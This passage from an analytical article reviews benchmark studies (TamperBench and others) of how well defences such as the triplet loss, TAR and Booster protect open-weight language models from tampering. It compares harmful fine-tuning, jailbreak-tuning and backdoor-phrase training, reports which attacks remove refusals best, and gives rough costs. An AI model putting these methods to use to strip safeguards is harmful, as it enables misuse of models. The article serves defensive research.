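By this measure the attack was at least 2.5 times as large as the other two, rather than 10 or 20 times. It still took only about 17 hours on two H200 graphics cards, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per card per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would deter only an attacker who had to assemble the data from scratch, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such data relates to the damage it does.

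Caution is also warranted because the team that built this defence ran the attacks, and earlier defences proved less durable than claimed when other teams repeated the tests. The models are also weak. The unfiltered one got 43.2% on the harder questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so there was less knowledge to keep out. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

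The success with knowledge does not extend to refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two models from another team, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to some prompts. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for a general tendency such as complying with requests, which a model can learn without any particular fact. The models are small, so this explanation is tentative, but it is a reason not to treat TamperBench's results on refusals as evidence against filtering, or the results of *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that refusals can last.

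### Tests that cover only fine-tuning

A good result against fine-tuning also doesn't show that a model resists other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some safeguards built to resist fine-tuning fail against methods that need no training. TamperTest includes only fine-tuning, so its integral cannot reflect such a failure, however many steps it covers. TamperBench includes one attack that leaves the weights unchanged. If a safeguard failed against it, the worst-case score would rise, but among attacks of that kind, a low score would be evidence only about that one.

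## What did tuned attacks find about the triplet defence and the others?

No model in TamperBench withstood every attack. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine attacks and tuned each attack separately for each model. In the later, KDD 2026 version of their paper, every worst-case StrongREJECT score is above 0.74, even though an attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score.

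Sixteen of the models are ordinary releases from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The other five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with defences applied, including the triplet defence and TAR.

### Which attacks did the most damage

The table gives the average score over all 21 models for each of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks.

| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
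|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The three kinds of jailbreak-tuning differ in the prompt they add to the harmful examples. The competing-objectives prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. The backdoor version teaches the model to comply when it sees a fixed phrase, and style modulation uses a neutral-sounding description of the context. Multilingual fine-tuning is a separate attack that trains the model on harmful examples in another language.

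Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. If all nine attacks were equally strong, each would come first on only two or three models, so this lead is probably not due to chance. But full fine-tuning scores just 0.02 lower on average, so a defence that blocked only competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning would achieve little.

The embedding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged, was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The two benign attacks, full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text, also made models more harmful, with little loss of capability.

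### Differences between ordinary models

Some undefended models seem to resist tampering better than others, but the pattern depends on the family. The Qwen3 models post-trained to follow instructions generally end up less harmful than their base versions. Qwen3-4B has a worst-case score of 0.85 and a malicious average of 0.76, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama family, the instruction-tuned models usually end up more harmful than the base models. Both refuse at similar rates after an attack, but the instruction-tuned models give better answers, especially at 1 billion weights.

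These comparisons help in judging the size of a defence's effect. The gap of 0.08 between the two Qwen3-4B models is larger than the benefit of most defences described below, even though Qwen3's post-training wasn't designed to resist fine-tuning. Part of the gap comes from weaker answers.

A model can score high after an attack even if the attack removed little of its safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the benchmark, but it had already scored 0.64 before any tampering. Its base version scored 0.31 before tampering, probably because it followed instructions poorly.

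### Two verdicts on the triplet defence

The abstract of the February 2026 version calls the triplet defence "a leading alignment-stage defense". In the abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hossain and colleagues praise it more strongly, as "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". The KDD abstract concludes that current alignment-stage defences largely fail against tuned attacks, and it doesn't single out any of them.

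The KDD version compares the released triplet model with undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct as follows.

| Measure | No defence | Triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious average | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Worst-case score | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Benign average | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.45 |

The worst-case difference of 0.01 is well within the measurement error, since a StrongREJECT score based on 313 requests can be off by several times as much. The triplet defence therefore gives no measurable protection against someone who has the weights and tunes the attack.

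The triplet defence does better against benign fine-tuning, after which the model's harmfulness score is about a quarter lower than the undefended model's. The defended model also loses almost no general knowledge, so the defence could be useful to a developer who worries mainly about accidents. However, the benign average measures how harmful a model is after fine-tuning, not how much more harmful it has become, so some of the gap may have existed before fine-tuning.

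The February conclusion was reasonable given the results at the time. The table below shows the malicious averages from the fine-tuned evaluator in both versions, and how often the attacked models refused, according to the rubric evaluator.

| | February version | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Score, no defence | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Score, triplet | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Score, TAR | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Refusal rate, no defence | 0.15 | 0.10 |
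| Refusal rate, triplet | 0.38 | at most 0.15 |
| Refusal rate, TAR | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The upper limit of 0.15 follows from the triplet model's malicious average of 0.85, since every refusal scores zero.

In February, the triplet model had the lower score of the two defences in the table and refused more than twice as often as the undefended model. It also still scored at least 40% on MMLU-Pro, while TAR fell to 16%. But a score of 0.52 after an attack is still high, so even these results showed only that the triplet defence did better than the other defences, not that it could keep a model safe.

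The paper no longer draws its earlier conclusion about the triplet defence, but that conclusion still appears on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation. FAR.AI's page for the paper carries the February abstract. On its page *Saad Hossain*, which lists the first author's publications, the triplet defence is described as the strongest alignment-stage defence.

### What changed between the versions

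Hossain and colleagues changed several parts of the test between the two versions.

| Part of the test | February version | KDD version | Could it explain the triplet result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for jailbreak-tuning | 5,000 examples, 2% harmful | 100% harmful | Yes |
| Judge for the main results | Rubric evaluator | Rubric evaluator | No |
| MMLU-Pro test for the utility bound | 140 questions | 560 questions, new format | Possibly in part |
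| Ported defences | None | Seven, on three base models | No |

A change of judge is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the main results come from the rubric evaluator in both versions. The fine-tuned evaluator shows the same change. It scored the triplet model 0.25 safer than the undefended model in the February version and only 0.06 safer in the KDD version.

The ports can't explain the change either, because the verdict concerns a released checkpoint that the team did not have to rebuild.

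The harmful share of the jailbreak-tuning data is the most likely cause. In February, the three jailbreak-tuning attacks mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones and went through the data one to three times, so the model processed a harmful example at most 300 times. With purely harmful data, the model processes 50 times as many harmful examples in the same number of steps.

A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose the malicious average covers the six fine-tuning attacks in the first table, and that the triplet defence did nothing in February against the three that already used purely harmful data. Those three would then have scored about 0.77, as they did on average without a defence. For the overall average to be 0.52, the three jailbreak-tuning attacks must have averaged

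$$2 \times 0.52 - 0.77 = 0.27.$$

A defence could plausibly hold a diluted attack to 0.27 and fail against the undiluted one. The triplet model's better result under benign fine-tuning also suggests that the defence helps when the pressure on the model's refusals is mild. But the split is hypothetical, and the defence may have had some effect on all six attacks in February.

Other differences between models shrank at the same time. Under the rubric evaluator, Qwen3-8B scored 0.09 below its base version in February (0.74 against 0.83) and about 0.02 below it in the KDD version. For Qwen3-4B, the separate marks for refusal, specificity and convincingness imply a February gap of about 0.19, which later fell to 0.08. Stronger attacks would produce this pattern, because they would push most models near the top of the scale whatever their starting point.

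TAR was an exception, because its score under the fine-tuned evaluator fell from 0.56 to 0.41 and it refused more often, when stronger attacks should have done the opposite. The smaller MMLU-Pro test may explain this, since more harmful but badly damaged models could pass it by chance. TAR's starting score on that test was 16%, and at that level only about two correct answers separated a pass from a failure.

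By the same reasoning, the larger test is unlikely to have caused the triplet reversal. A test that catches more damaged models should lower the reported harmfulness, but the triplet model's score rose. The new format is harder to rule out as a cause, because fine-tuning might damage a model's answers more in one format than in the other. That would change which attacks pass the bound.

The effect of attack length also can't be separated from the effect of the data. The search chooses the number of steps and the learning rate for each model, so the winning attack on a new data mixture may differ from the old one in both, as well as in its data. A separate search was also run for each version, and an attack on the same checkpoint can give a different result with another seed. The evidence favours the share of harmful data as the main cause of the reversal, but no published comparison changes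 only that share.

An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to mix in harmless data, so it is fair for the KDD protocol to use purely harmful data. This protocol is closer to the threat that the benchmark sets out to model.

### Seven defences on three base models

The released checkpoints are all versions of one model, so they can't show whether the methods work on other models. For the KDD version, the team applied its ports of seven defences to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then ran the same tuned attacks on each of the 21 resulting models. These are separate from the 21 defended models in the main benchmark.

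| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, triplet, RSN-Tune, SDD | Malicious average within 0.04 of no defence on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Malicious average down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro down from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models, malicious average still at least 0.70 |

The triplet defence had already failed on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model that Simko and colleagues used for their main experiments. The new result shows that it also gives little or no protection on Qwen3-8B, a model from another family.

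TAR is the only defence that had a visible effect without ruining the Llama models, but the effect is small and appears on only one of the three. The original TAR checkpoint did better, with a malicious average of at most 0.62, compared with 0.79 for the port. Both use the same code, so the difference may come from the training run. It may also be related to the checkpoint's loss of capability.

An attacker would also care more about TAR's worst case than its average. The checkpoint's worst-case score is 0.76, which is 0.12 below the undefended model's. At least one attack therefore did much better than average, and an attacker who tried all nine would find it.

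The CTRL and T-Vaccine Llama models had malicious averages up to 0.15 below the undefended model's, but this is weak evidence of protection. The models were too damaged to be useful to a developer, and the damage itself could account for much of the lower harmfulness. More importantly, harmful fine-tuning still brought them to 0.70 or above, so even this much damage to their general knowledge did not stop them from giving specific and convincing answers to harmful requests.

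### Tuning the defence as well as the attack

The attacks had a clear advantage in these tests because the researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model but took most of the defences' settings from the original papers. To see how much this mattered, they tuned two defences, Booster and TAR-V (the one-step variant of TAR).

They used the weakened LoRA attack mentioned earlier (at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data) and followed the same procedure for each of the three base models:

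1. Try 40 configurations of the weakened attack on the undefended model and keep the most harmful one.
2. Search for the defence settings that best withstand this attack.
3. Tune the attack again on the defended model, at both weakened and full strength.

The last step matters because it lets the attacker respond to the defence. Otherwise, a defence could do well just by fitting one attack configuration.

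Tuning helped against the weakened attack, though unevenly. Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, the best result for any defence in these tests, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. TAR-V reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

At full strength, both defences scored at least 0.82 with all settings. The undefended Qwen3-8B scores 0.81 under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, so Booster no longer had an advantage on that model.

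The two attacks use very different amounts of harmful data. If each batch has 64 examples, the largest size in the February search, 64 steps at 2% include about 80 harmful examples. The longest LoRA attack in that search, with 512 steps of purely harmful data, processes more than 32,000, counting repeats. Booster's protection must fail somewhere between these two amounts, and where it fails matters a great deal in practice. A defence that withstands only the weakened attack might be useful to a provider of fine-tuning services who can detect anything above a few per cent of harmful data, but it would be of almost no use to the developer of an open-weight model.

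The experiment also shows that a defence can look promising under an attack that resembles a customer's data. The February version's jailbreak-tuning used the same 2% share but ran for longer and added jailbreak prompts. The triplet defence's early success may have been the same kind as Booster's.

### Whether default settings were fair

The default settings may well understate what some defences can do. Authors choose settings for particular models, and Booster's and T-Vaccine's earlier results came largely from Llama-2-7B. A developer protecting a new model would try out some settings before releasing it, just as an attacker does afterwards.

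The results for the tuned defences support this complaint as far as capability is concerned. Tuning reduced the damage to MMLU-Pro scores in five of the six combinations of defence and base model, even though the search selected only for lower harmfulness after the attack, so the default settings had evidently done more damage than necessary in those cases. Booster lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with its tuned settings. TAR-V lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 0.13 with its default settings and by 0.07 with its tuned settings.

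Even the smaller loss, 0.08, is about 18% of the roughly 0.45 that Llama 3 8B Instruct scores without the defence. TamperBench rejects attacks that lower a model's score by more than 10%, and by that standard the tuned defence does too much damage before any attack begins.

The complaint about default settings is much weaker against the main verdict. If those settings had caused Booster to fail against the full-strength attack, better ones should have helped at least a little, but the tuned versions failed too. Tuning directly against the strong attack might still do better, because the settings that best resist 64 steps of training on diluted harmful data may not be the best for a long, purely harmful run. Hossain and colleagues did not try this, and they tuned only two of the seven defences.

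The choice of settings is less of a problem for the triplet defence on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The released checkpoint uses the defence developers' own settings on the model they worked with most, and it did no better than the port. But they chose the margins and weights to resist adversarial prompts and embeddings. Other settings might hold up better under fine-tuning, though nothing in the triplet loss makes this likely.

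A related objection is that TamperBench tests the triplet defence on a task it wasn't designed for. Simko and colleagues never claimed resistance to fine-tuning, so its failure here doesn't contradict their paper. The benchmark also makes little use of embedding attacks, the kind they used. In the February version, the embedding attack ran in one fixed configuration because each run took about three hours on an A100, an expensive graphics card. A single configuration is weak evidence either way, since the choice of configuration greatly affected the rankings in Simko and colleagues' own tests. These objections don't help a developer who publishes the weights, because an attacker can fine-tune them whatever the defence was designed to withstand.

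### Trials on larger models

Nearly all these results come from models with at most 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary trials on two larger models, with 30 configurations per attack instead of 40. The LoRA attack used only 64 harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful LoRA | Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
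| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.83 | — |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.93 | — |

The larger models were at least as harmful as the small ones under LoRA fine-tuning, and Qwen3-32B's harmfulness was within 0.01 of Qwen3-8B's under jailbreak-tuning. The attacker had fewer attempts against the larger models, so a full search might have found a more damaging attack.

The 70-billion-weight Llama scored 0.93, higher than the worst-case score of any undefended model with 7 to 8 billion weights. A larger model is also likely to write better answers, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its refusals were easier to remove.

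The trials on the two larger models show that the problem exists at this scale. Neither model had an added defence, so the trials don't show whether Booster, TAR or the triplet defence would do better or worse there.
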